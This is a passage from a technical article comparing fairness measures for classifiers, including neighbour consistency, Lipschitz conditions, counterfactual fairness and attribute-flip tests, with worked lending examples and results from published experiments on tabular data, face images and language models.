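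Suppose A has no effect on anybody's record, and 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a protected group. The lender refuses all 20 because they belong to it and approves the other 980. With k = 5 and A left out of the distance, each of the 20 has five unprotected neighbours, all approved, so each has the largest possible gap, 1, and their gaps total 20. If neighbours are mostly mutual, the 20 also appear about 100 times among the neighbours of unprotected people, and each appearance adds a fifth, for about 20 more. Consistency is therefore about 1 − 40/1,000 = 0.96. The flip rate is 1, since every applicant would have got the opposite decision in the other group.

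More generally, if a share p of the pool is protected and spread evenly through it, a person and their neighbour belong to different groups with probability 2p(1 − p). A rule that depends only on A therefore has a consistency of about 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is lowest, at 0.5, when the groups are equally large, and it rises towards 1 as the protected group shrinks from there, even though the rule still discriminates totally against that group.

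The share of people whose decisions match those of at least half their neighbours would be 0.98, which is no more likely to raise concern. Reporting consistency by group would expose the lender, with a score of 0 for the protected applicants and about 0.98 for everyone else. Changing A in each record and rerunning the classifier would also expose the lender, because A affects nothing else in the record, so the altered record is the applicant's counterfactual twin.

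### What the Lipschitz condition rules out

The strict condition would not have missed those 20 people. Plečko and Bareinboim explain why in causal terms. If the distance ignores A, two people with the same features but different values of A are at distance zero, so they must have the same chance of a favourable outcome. This rules out any direct effect of A (one that remains when every other feature stays fixed) under certain assumptions, mainly that no hidden cause links the outcome with A or with the features. The condition permits effects that pass through the features, so rule G can treat equal scores equally and still flip half its decisions.

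Plečko and Bareinboim give an example in which a hidden cause does exist. Two companies score job candidates, and the distance between two candidates is the difference between their aptitude test results. Nobody records age. To keep the algebra simple, age takes the values 0 and 1 and always equals A, the variable for sex.

- Company A: hiring score = A − age + test + luck
- Company B: test = age + preparation, and hiring score = preparation + luck

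Company A adds a point for sex and subtracts one for age. These cancel, so candidates with equal test results have equal expected scores, and the condition holds even though the company directly favours one sex. Company B rewards preparation and ignores sex, so it does not discriminate directly, but the condition still fails. Among candidates with the same test result, age contributes one point of the result for those with A = 1, so they have prepared less and score one point lower on average.

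Company A fails counterfactual fairness and company B satisfies it, the opposite of their results under consistency. Changing only a candidate's sex moves their score by one point at company A and leaves it unchanged at company B. The two measures disagree even though sex has no effect on the test.

That disagreement is about scores the companies have already given, which depend on something outside the record. Suppose someone trains a predictor of each company's scores on sex and test results. For company A, the best prediction is the test result, which satisfies both criteria. For company B, it is the test result minus the sex variable A, which violates both. The criteria therefore agree about these predictors, as the limits above imply when c is zero. Company B ignored sex in its scoring, but a predictor trained on its scores learns to penalise one sex.

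A distance can also leave out too much. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company hires accountants by their results on an accountancy test, and an outside authority defines the distance between two candidates as the difference in their results. Women score one point higher than men of the same age. They also tend to leave the profession earlier, so female candidates are younger, and younger candidates score lower. The two patterns cancel out, so men and women have identical distributions of results. A candidate's chance of being hired rises gradually with the result, so the Lipschitz condition holds, and both sexes are hired at the same rate.

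Counterfactual fairness fails, however, because if a male candidate had been a woman of the same age, he would have done one point better, and his chance of a job would have been about 15 percentage points higher on average (the paper gives 14). Plečko and Bareinboim add that the cancellation might be acceptable if women leave for other careers by choice, but not if something drives them out, though the data look the same in both cases.

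### When the groups have different records

A rule that treats similar people similarly can still favour one group, and Dwork and colleagues use the earthmover distance to limit by how much. If we picture each group as a heap of earth spread over the possible records, this is the shortest average distance the earth must travel to turn one heap into the other. Under a Lipschitz condition with constant L, the two groups' average chances of approval differ by at most L times this distance.

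Computing the earth mover's distance involves pairing members of one group with members of the other. The two people in each pair have chances of a given outcome that differ by at most L times the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by at most L times the average distance across pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. Dwork and colleagues, who set L to 1, also prove that this limit can't be improved if no two people are more than 1 apart, because some classifier always reaches it.

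For the eight applicants, turning one group's scores into the other's means moving each person three points on average. With a chance of X/10, the limit on the gap between the groups' average chances is 0.3. The lender reaches this limit, since the average chance is 0.3 when A = 0 and 0.6 when A = 1. The groups have identical distributions of U, so the earthmover distance between them on U is zero, and every rule that satisfies the condition on U also satisfies demographic parity.

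However, a small difference between groups doesn't imply a small difference between twins, because the pairing with the smallest total distance may not match people with their twins. Suppose A reversed the order of the scores, so that X = 6 − U when A = 1. The applicants with A = 1 would score 5, 4, 2 and 1, the same four numbers as the other group. The earthmover distance on X would be zero and parity would hold, but somebody with U = 1 would have a chance of 0.1 in one group and 0.5 in the other.

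Plečko and Bareinboim object that the guarantee is of little use if the distance counts every recorded feature. The earthmover distance is then zero only if A is statistically unrelated to all of them, so parity follows only for groups that already had no differences. This also leaves no room for what US law calls business necessity, which can justify a requirement that affects groups unequally if it is necessary for the job.

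For groups that do differ, Dwork and colleagues instead propose requiring parity and keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxing it between groups. Rule F, for example, approves half of each group and satisfies the condition within each group with L = 0.5, but it gives opposite decisions to the two people who score 4. One reason Dwork and colleagues give for relaxing the condition is that distances between members of different groups may be less reliable than distances within a group, as when scores carry a three-point advantage.

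### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rule F satisfies both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. Loftus and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity, and Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the two are basically equivalent. If Rosenblatt and Witter are right, an auditor can learn from the flip rate how a rule treats groups, but nothing more about how it treats individuals.

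One half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument holds if U has the same distribution in both groups. A counterfactually fair prediction doesn't change when A changes, so under this assumption the predictions also have the same distribution in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter defend the assumption on moral grounds, arguing that people's underlying merit should not depend on race or sex. Silva accepts the implication in this special case, but points out that it fails when other variables link A with U. Suppose the four applicants with A = 1 had U values of 1, 2, 2 and 4. Rule F would still give everyone the same decision as their twin, but it would approve one of the four instead of two.

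Rosenblatt and Witter's experiment on the law school data shows that the assumption can fail. They tested whether the hidden variables had the same median in groups defined by race and sex. They found no significant difference for the estimated knowledge in the level 2 model (p = 0.95), but a significant one for the LSAT residuals in the level 3 model (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), and the level 3 predictions violated parity. Silva replies that calling such a method counterfactually fair means nothing if its causal model is wrong. On either view, someone who has built a predictor from residuals can't assume that it satisfies parity.

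The other half of the argument starts from a predictor that satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter define the hidden variable as this predictor's output. Because of parity, the variable is independent of A, as they require. A new predictor that simply outputs this variable doesn't change with A, so they call it counterfactually fair.

Rule K shows the problem with Rosenblatt and Witter's construction. The rule satisfies parity because it approves two of the four applicants in each group. The construction treats "approved by rule K" as a permanent trait that each person would have kept in the other group, but the lender's equation implies that every applicant would have received the opposite decision there. Silva calls this error reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause.

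Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness for a specified causal model, as Nilforoshan and colleagues had shown. They consider a setting where the analyst has only the predictor and may build any causal model. The theorem is true in that setting, but it shows only that the predictor is fair under some conceivable causal model. Silva notes that an opponent has the same freedom and can choose a model that fits the data equally well but under which the predictor is unfair.

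Their proposal that a fair algorithm should preserve group ordering is still useful. Preserving group ordering means ranking the members of each group as the original, possibly unfair predictions did. Rule K breaks this requirement if the original predictions rise with X, because it refuses the applicants who score 7 and 8 and approves those with A = 1 who score 4 and 5. A rule that approves half of each group in order of score must approve the top two in each, so it is rule F. Parity and group ordering together guarantee counterfactual fairness here, but only because the three-point advantage leaves the order within each group unchanged. As Silva says, parity needs strong causal assumptions to imply counterfactual fairness.

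Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods based on position within a group were more accurate than the existing counterfactual methods. On the law school data, the two methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, lower than level 2 (0.936) but higher than level 3 (0.908). Their "level 1" model, which only deletes race and sex, had an error of 0.933. Silva objects that deleting these attributes is the approach Kusner and colleagues set out to replace.

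*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats the equivalence of counterfactual fairness and demographic parity as established, and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason. But demographic parity doesn't constrain which members of each group are selected. In an example from *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, a university satisfies demographic parity even though the only women it admits are those who faced fewer barriers.

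### Which group criterion matches depends on the bias

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, offer a more careful version of the link. They show that counterfactual fairness can correspond to different group criteria, depending on how the bias got into the data. Besides demographic parity, they consider equalised odds, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions among people with the same actual outcome, and calibration, which requires equal rates of the actual outcome among people with the same prediction. They work through three cases:

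- Measurement error: police record crimes by one group more often, although its members commit no more of them. Counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity.
- Selection on the outcome: a dataset contains only people who had laboratory tests, and both illness and social position make a test more likely. It corresponds to equalised odds.
- Selection on the features: a bank has data only on people who chose to be its customers, and that choice depends on their finances and their group. It corresponds to calibration.

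To test this, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult data and introduced each bias in turn. The counterfactually fair predictor nearly satisfied the matching criterion every time, with the groups differing by 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.004. On the other criteria, the groups differed by 0.08 to 0.82. An auditor who tested for parity in the second or third case would have wrongly concluded that the predictor was unfair.

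The experiment concerns the inference from counterfactual fairness to the group criterion. Inferring counterfactual fairness from the group criterion requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that no causal effects cancel exactly. Rule K violates it, since belonging to the group with A = 1 causes two people to be denied loans and two others to receive them. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for group fairness to enforce counterfactual fairness. But training a classifier until it satisfies parity rewards cancellations, so faithfulness is least safe to assume when a lender uses parity to enforce counterfactual fairness.

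### Photographs and hair length

In image classification, researchers have seen the flip rate fall while the difference between groups grew. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used two collections of face photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. The task was to recognise blond hair on CelebA and a smile on LFW. To make twins, the team used an image editor to change features such as facial hair and jawline. After five people checked the results, 230 of 720 pairs remained for CelebA and 144 of 632 for LFW. A second panel judged that the editor had changed the person's apparent sex correctly in at least 96 per cent of these.

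Jung and colleagues measured the flip rate on these pairs. On the original test photographs they measured how far each classifier was from equalised odds, taking the largest difference between the sexes in the rate of any prediction among people with the same true label. All figures are percentages:

| Training method | CelebA flip rate | CelebA group gap | LFW flip rate | LFW group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
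| Ordinary | 10.3 | 47.1 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5 | 51.0 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| SenSeI | 8.0 | 52.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| LASSI | 9.7 | 31.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

Counterfactual pairing trains the classifier to treat a photograph and its edited version alike. It cut the flip rate by three quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, but the group gap rose on both. SenSeI and LASSI, which are designed for individual fairness and train a classifier to treat similar images similarly, reduced the flip rate by only 6 to 22 per cent.

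Jung and colleagues attribute the wider group gaps to features that correlate with sex in the photographs but are not caused by it, such as hair length. An edited twin keeps the original hair, so a classifier that relies on hair length can treat every photograph like its twin and still treat men and women very differently. Jung and colleagues prove that, for a counterfactually fair classifier, the group gap can't exceed an average of the largest changes in prediction that could result from altering such a feature.

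The researchers tested this explanation by editing hair length without changing sex. This changed 15 per cent of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20 per cent of those of the classifier trained with counterfactual pairing. After learning to ignore sex, the second classifier seems to have relied more on hair length. The researchers' own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, trains a new classifier to match the ordinary one's average response to a photograph and its counterfactual twin. With this method, editing hair length changed only 11 per cent of predictions. The group gap on CelebA fell from 47.1 to 13.2, and accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points.

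Jung and colleagues conclude that methods aimed at group fairness barely affect the flip rate. Their LFW results fit this, but on CelebA one such method, MFD, reduced the flip rate from 10.3 to 4.6 per cent while cutting the group gap to 19.0.

The low flip rates also depend on what counts as a twin. The team treated sex as a set of visible bodily characteristics, which do not affect hair length. Someone who thinks social expectations about sex influence how people wear their hair would give many of the twins a different haircut, and a classifier that relied on hair length would then have a much higher flip rate.

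## Tests that change only the recorded attribute

The edited photographs kept the sitter's hair but changed the jawline and other visible features. An auditor with a table of records can alter even less. The attribute-flip test changes only the recorded value of A, leaves every other feature as it was, and checks whether the decision changes. The share of people whose decision changes is

attribute-flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Ŷ(aᵢ, xᵢ) ≠ Ŷ(a′ᵢ, xᵢ)]

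where aᵢ and xᵢ are person i's recorded attribute and features, and a′ᵢ is the other value of A. The counterfactual flip rate has the same form, except that the features on the right are those of the person's twin.

For the lender's applicant with A = 1 and a score of 5, the flipped record has A = 0 and a score of 5, but the twin's score is 2. The test therefore compares the applicant with a different person who has the same score, although it appears to compare the applicant with the same person in another group.

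### One test under two names

Many sources call this test counterfactual fairness. Google's *Fairness*, teaching material for developers, requires the same prediction for two examples that are identical except for a sensitive attribute. In its illustration, only six of 100 student applicants have a recorded group, and the auditor compares two equally qualified applicants, one from each group, without altering either record. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) studies how 26 people without AI expertise judge a credit-rating model. It too defines counterfactual fairness with all other feature values unchanged, and it lists consistency separately.

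Surveys disagree too. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) prints the original formula, in which changing A can change the features, but explains it as a world where only A has changed, "everything else remaining equal". *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) warns that changing the attribute alone does not produce a counterfactual sample. The confusion probably comes from shortening the explanation by Kusner and colleagues, who wrote of changing A while holding constant what does not causally depend on it. If everything else is held constant, their definition becomes the attribute-flip test.

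Other researchers call the result consistency. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) use both names. Their paper is titled *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, but they define fairness as "consistency under controlled perturbations" and say that they do not mean a formal causal property. The name "consistency" makes some sense because, if the distance ignores A, a person's nearest possible neighbour is a copy of their own record with A changed. One minus the attribute-flip rate is then the consistency score for k = 1 when each person's only neighbour is that copy.

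### Gender-and-race consistency and spouse consistency

The best-known scores of this kind come from Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. They used the Adult data to predict who earns at least $50,000, treating gender and race as binary. For gender-and-race consistency, they made four copies of each record, one for each combination of gender and race, and measured the share of people whose four copies all got the same prediction. For spouse consistency, they made two copies, one marked "husband" and the other "wife". The copies were otherwise identical, so each pair included a male wife or a female husband.

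The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies for high and low earners. The gender gap summarises how much the share of correct predictions within each income class differs between men and women.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Gender-and-race consistency | Spouse consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 0.865 | 0.848 | 0.179 |
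| Projection | 82.7% | 1.00 | 0.868 | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.984 | 0.934 | 0.068 |

Before training, projection removes gender, race and the combination of other features that best predicts gender. The network then receives identical inputs for all four copies, which guarantees a perfect score. Yet changing "husband" to "wife" still altered 13 per cent of predictions, and the gender gap remained large.

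SenSR, the researchers' own method, trains the network on versions of each record shifted along those same directions to make the network perform as badly as possible. Yurochkin and colleagues point out that SenSR improved spouse consistency even though they had not explicitly designed it to ignore the words "husband" and "wife". Those words probably had a lot of weight in the combination that predicts gender, but projection removed the same combination and raised spouse consistency by only two percentage points, so most of SenSR's improvement must come from the training. SenSR lowered balanced accuracy by four points.

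Both scores are still in use. Zhao and Ng reported them in 2026 alongside consistency with nearest neighbours, so a single paper can contain several "consistency" figures that measure different things.

### When the flipped record is the twin

The attribute-flip test is equivalent to counterfactual fairness if A causes none of the other features that the classifier uses, either directly or through other variables. As with level 1 predictors, setting A to a′ for a fixed U then leaves those features at the person's values x. The classifier's input for the twin is therefore (a′, x), which is the flipped record.

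Every person therefore passes both tests or fails both, so the two flip rates are equal. This holds for every value of U, even when the record leaves U uncertain. If race and age are correlated in a dataset but neither causes the other, changing race alone still gives the right twin for a classifier that uses only those two attributes.

In the lender's case, A does affect the score. Here are the results for the eight applicants, with U calculated as X − 3A and consistency measured on X with k = 1:

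| Rule | Approves if | Counterfactual flip rate | Attribute-flip rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | U is at least 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G | X is at least 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| H | A = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| J | U is 1 or 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| K | X is 4 or 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rule G ignores A, so all eight applicants pass the attribute-flip test, although half of them would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Rule F is counterfactually fair but requires a score of 4 when A = 0 and 7 when A = 1, so changing A alone reverses the decision for the four people who score 4 or 5. The test agrees with consistency on both rules because both measures compare people with the same or similar scores. Rule H uses only A, so it meets the condition in the proof, and its two flip rates are equal.

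Any classifier that does not use A as an input passes this test, because its inputs are the same for both records. Deleting race from the inputs therefore guarantees a perfect result, no matter how much the remaining features reveal about race.

### What a changed decision proves

If a classifier does not randomise, a single changed decision proves that it uses A directly, since nothing else in the record changed. The auditor needs only permission to run the classifier on altered records, not a causal model, distance measure or pool of neighbours. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the test is appealing because the hiring audit can present each suspect decision together with the change that reversed it. The paper also states that the test measures influence within the model, not causation in the real world.

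Using A directly does not always harm the people it affects. Rule F fails the test because it uses A to subtract the three points that A added, and the car insurer that used race to correct for a preference for red cars would fail for the same reason. A lender may still have legal reasons to avoid rule F. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits treating groups differently even when their outcomes appear equal.

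Some flipped records also describe people who are unlikely to exist. Relabelling the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 1 as A = 1 gives U = −2 under the lender's equation, far below anyone in the pool. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* rejects the "naive" flip for a similar reason, because changing race while keeping a postcode in a segregated city may produce a combination that the data rarely or never contain. A classifier's output for such a record may reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs as much as how it treats race.

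The paper's alternative, the Prediction Flip Rate, compares each applicant with the most similar real person from the other group who had the same actual outcome. Similarity depends only on financial features such as income and debt. The rate is therefore one minus a form of consistency, with k = 1 and neighbours from the other group only. On the German credit data, where sex was the protected attribute, an ordinary network gave at least 24 per cent of people a different decision from their match. But matched people can differ in many features, so a different decision no longer proves that the network used sex.

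### Changing some of the other features

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, used two kinds of altered record. The first changed only race, which they say "ignores causal propagation". For the second, a language model also changed any features it classified as affected by race. They discarded records that conflicted with a causal diagram estimated from the data, which removed 32 per cent of the language model's records for a dataset on urinary infections in small children and 23 per cent for COMPAS.

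Anderson and colleagues then used each kind of record to derive a correction to the internal activations of a prediction network, and tested each correction on both datasets. Corrections based on changing race alone reduced the average gap between original and altered predictions by 0.089 to 0.154 in three of four cases, but increased it by 0.165 in the fourth. Corrections based on the language model's records reduced the gap in all four cases, but only by 0.018 to 0.088, and they usually lowered accuracy less. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the first kind of correction captured more than race because the flipped records were unrealistic. They acknowledge that the two sets of records also differed in size and filtering, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The language model's judgement is also a weak substitute for a causal model that people can inspect.

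*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* concerns vertical federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their records. For example, a bank may hold account histories while an employer holds incomes. The model does not receive the protected attribute A, so changing A alone would never change a decision. The method instead edits features that policy allows A to influence, keeps features that A does not affect, and counts changed decisions. The paper calls its goal "selective counterfactual consistency".

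On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, the new method had a flip rate of 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.68 to 1.56 per cent for four other methods. When the data were split less evenly, its rate was 0.12 per cent and theirs were 6.2 to 8.2 per cent. The edits leave forbidden proxies for age unchanged, so these rates do not show that the model does not use them. A model that used only a proxy would have a flip rate of zero. The path-specific version of counterfactual fairness instead changes only the forbidden features.

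### Names and pronouns in text

A text has no column for sex or race, so auditors swap names, pronouns or words such as "female". The method comes from studies that send employers matching CVs under different names. Yurochkin and colleagues used a simple version to test a network that rates words as positive or negative. It rated names typical of white Americans more favourably than names typical of Black Americans, by an average of 7.01 in raw score. The training method SenSR, used with a general list of baby names, cut the gap to 0.30. Training with the test names themselves cut it to 0.11, but left a larger gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food (1.11, compared with 0.23 for the general list). A system can therefore learn to pass a name-swap test while still responding to other signs of ethnicity.

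Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 language models that assess call-centre workers from transcripts of 3,000 real calls. Altering a transcript changed between 5.4 and 13.0 per cent of yes/no judgements, depending on the model. These figures include alterations that concerned politeness or past performance, not only protected attributes. For ethnicity and religion, the team swapped names in one version and added cues such as Spanish words or "Inshallah" in another. The second version is closer to a counterfactual twin, since someone from another background might well speak differently, but inserting a phrase is far from modelling how that person would have handled the call.

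Language models can also give different answers to the same text, which makes a raw flip rate hard to interpret. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. They built 9,346 pairs of case descriptions from hospital records, changing the patient's first name and gender but keeping the symptoms, vital signs and medicines. In another condition, they removed the name, gender and age from both descriptions. The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the male version did.

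| Model | Flip rate, name and gender swapped | Flip rate, details removed | Ratio, swapped | Ratio, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews treated flip rates below 5 per cent as chance variation and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. But once the details are removed, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical, so any remaining flips are noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, this noise is about as large as the supposed effect of gender, or larger. Removing age may make the ratings less stable, so running each unchanged description twice would be a better check. Young and Matthews did this only for Gemini,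 whose rating changed in 2 of 499 cases.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because noise should favour neither sex. DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent rating about twice as often as the male version, and this imbalance disappeared when the details were removed. For chest pain, 91 flips went against the female version and 10 against the male. Changing only the gender words gave DeepSeek a ratio of 1.57, while replacing the name with another of the same sex and race gave 1.02. The flip rate alone would have shown almost no difference between these two changes, because the gender change altered 11.0 per cent of ratings and the name change altered 9.9 per cent.

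## Experiments that measure both

Experiments could show whether a classifier that improves on one measure also tends to improve on the other. Zhao and Ng trained models to make predictions that agree for neighbouring individuals, and reported attribute-flip scores for those models. Ehyaei and colleagues measured counterfactual flips and disagreement within a small causal neighbourhood. Neither team reported both k-nearest-neighbour consistency and the counterfactual flip rate; each used a similar measure in place of one of them.

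### Training for agreement with neighbours

Zhao and Ng add a penalty to ordinary training: the average squared gap between each person's score and the weighted mean score of their neighbours, multiplied by a weight λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and the largest value they tried was 500. They trained small neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, then computed consistency from yes/no decisions with k = 5. The table lists consistency and AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

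| Dataset | λ | AUC | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.877 | 0.893 |
| Adult | 5 | 0.877 | 0.912 |
| Adult | 500 | 0.874 | 0.947 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.674 | 0.880 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 0.673 | 0.911 |
| COMPAS | 50 | 0.627 | 0.971 |
| COMPAS | 500 | 0.618 | 0.990 |

The strongest penalty removed half the inconsistency on the Adult dataset with almost no reduction in AUC. On COMPAS it removed more than nine tenths of it, but the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing.

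A classifier that gives everyone the same decision has perfect consistency. On COMPAS, the average difference between two neighbours' scores fell from 0.280 to 0.089, so the scores still varied but were much closer together. If they nearly all fell on the same side of the cut-off, nearly every defendant got the same decision, and the consistency of 0.990 would mean little. The share of defendants predicted to reoffend would show whether this happened. On Adult, the average difference fell only from 0.262 to 0.197, so that model was far from constant.

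The attribute-flip scores mostly rose too. In Zhao and Ng's graphs, gender-and-race consistency generally improved with λ on both datasets, and so did spouse consistency on Adult, with some dips at medium weights. One would expect this from a flatter model, which reacts less to any change in a record, whether or not the change involves race or sex.

The gender-and-race scores are hard to interpret, though. Zhao and Ng exclude protected attributes from the inputs, so every model should score 1 even without a penalty. They don't explain how they made the altered copies. The spouse scores are easier to interpret, because the inputs can still include the words "husband" and "wife" after gender is removed.

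The choice of distance also limits the experiment. Zhao and Ng use no causal model, but before training they remove from the features the main directions along which the groups' averages differ, and they look for neighbours among these adjusted records. In the earlier example of two agencies whose scores both include a three-point advantage, the adjustment would leave only the difference between the scores if the groups were otherwise alike. Any model trained on that difference is counterfactually fair, with or without the penalty. Real features are less orderly, but in this simple case the fairness that might be credited to consistency would come from the adjustment.

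There is also some evidence that, conversely, a model can do well on attribute flips without giving people scores close to their neighbours'. SenSR had a gender-and-race consistency of 0.984 in its designers' own test on Adult. When Zhao and Ng tested it, half the people had scores more than 0.005 from their neighbours' mean, compared with 18 per cent under the new penalty. SenSR had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.767 against 0.737. However, the two tests used different inputs, and 0.005 is a very strict tolerance.

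### Twins and neighbours measured side by side

Ehyaei and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in their 2023 experiments. They measured the counterfactual flip rate and the share of people for whom someone with the same protected attribute, within a causal distance of 0.05, would get the opposite decision. We call this share the neighbour disagreement rate. Their main measure, the unfair area, is less useful here because it counts every flipped decision and so tends to fall whenever the flip rate does.

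Two of the six datasets, Adult and COMPAS, are real. Both use sex as the protected attribute, and their equations are based on causal diagrams that Nabi and Shpitser proposed in 2018. The other four datasets are generated from equations that researchers wrote. The protected attribute, A, affects no other feature in the "independent" data and two features in the "linear" and "non-linear" data. The "loan" data imitate bank records in which gender affects education, income and loan size.

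CAPIFY, the team's own training method, penalises wrong predictions for a person's twin, treating the person's actual outcome as correct. It also penalises predictions that change quickly around each record. The table shows averages over 100 runs, with ordinary training before the arrow and CAPIFY after it. The Matthews coefficient measures how well decisions match outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

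| Dataset | Counterfactual flip rate | Neighbour disagreement | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.18 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.53 → 0.49 |
| COMPAS | 0.17 → 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.35 → 0.25 |
| Independent | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.44 → 0.45 |
| Linear | 0.43 → 0.15 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.34 → 0.23 |
| Loan | 0.35 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.39 |
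| Non-linear | 0.54 → 0.36 | 0.41 → 0.24 | 0.71 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.25 |

On the real data, the flip rate fell by more than 80%, while neighbour disagreement barely changed. On three of the artificial datasets, both fell substantially.

The team also tested four other methods, so we can check whether methods with fewer flips also had less neighbour disagreement. We calculated the correlation between the two rates on each dataset from the rounded averages for all six methods. It is 0.99 on the independent data, 0.64 on the linear, 0.91 on the loan and 0.88 on the non-linear data, but −0.53 on Adult and 0.05 on COMPAS. Six methods are very few for a correlation. On the real data, five of the six also had neighbour disagreement of 0.04 or 0.05, which left hardly any variation and little room for improvement.

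The exception on real data was a method by Ross and colleagues, which trains a classifier to keep everyone within a small change of a favourable decision. On Adult it cut the flip rate from 0.18 to 0.08 but raised neighbour disagreement from 0.04 to 0.11, presumably because it moves people closer to the decision boundary. Accuracy fell to 0.68.

Two of the methods train for stability around each record without using twins. Adversarial learning trains the classifier on the most damaging small change to each record. On the linear data it raised the flip rate from 0.43 to 0.90 and also made predictions less stable, with neighbour disagreement rising from 0.18 to 0.26. The locally linear regulariser penalises abrupt changes in the predictions. On COMPAS it left neighbour disagreement at 0.04 and nearly doubled the flip rate, from 0.17 to 0.32. On the loan and non-linear data it reduced both rates.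 Training for stability can therefore reduce the flip rate, but it doesn't do so reliably.

A training target that covers both measures also does not guarantee an improvement in either. The team's simpler method, causal adversarial learning, trains on the most damaging record in the causal neighbourhood, including twins. If this training worked perfectly, the classifier would treat twins and neighbours alike. In practice, its flip rate was 0.18 on Adult, the same as with ordinary training, and 0.90 on the linear data. Ehyaei and colleagues attribute the method's poor accuracy to known difficulties with this kind of optimisation.

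Some of the neighbour disagreement rates look too high. For the independent and linear data, the team used logistic regression, and the background variables behind the features follow bell curves. At most about 4 per cent of people can then be within 0.05 of the boundary, assuming ordinary straight-line distance. Ordinary training on the independent data gave a rate of 0.04, but the six methods' rates on the linear data run from 0.09 to 0.27, which the definition doesn't account for. The loan and non-linear results, which come from neural networks, are better evidence that the two rates move together.

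CAPIFY probably did not improve on Adult by giving nearly everyone the same decision, because its Matthews coefficient was still 0.49 and a constant classifier would score 0. It compares less well with a constant classifier on the artificial data. In the linear data, the equations imply that approving everyone would be right about 60 per cent of the time, and CAPIFY was right 62 per cent of the time. In the non-linear data, CAPIFY's decisions carried some information, with a coefficient of 0.25, but were right only 45 per cent of the time. The better of approving everyone and refusing everyone would be right at least half the time, with perfect scores of zero for flip rate and neighbour disagreement.

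The artificial and real datasets also differ in whether the causal model is known to be correct. In the artificial data the equations are true by construction, so a fall in the flip rate means that more people would get the same decision as their twins. For Adult and COMPAS, the team used the same assumed equations to train CAPIFY and to test it. The fall from 0.18 to 0.03 shows that the training worked as intended. It doesn't show that actual women would be treated as they would have been as men, because that depends on equations the experiment didn't test. Kusner and colleagues' law school study had the same limitation.

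### Learning the distance from labelled pairs

In their 2024 paper, Ehyaei and colleagues trained a classifier using the causal distance they had learned from labelled examples. Their method, ECAPIFY, estimates each person's twins from that distance and then trains much as CAPIFY does. They compared it with ordinary training, adversarial learning and CAPIFY on Adult, COMPAS and the linear and non-linear data. In their bar charts, ECAPIFY reduces the unfair area about as much as CAPIFY while keeping accuracy high.

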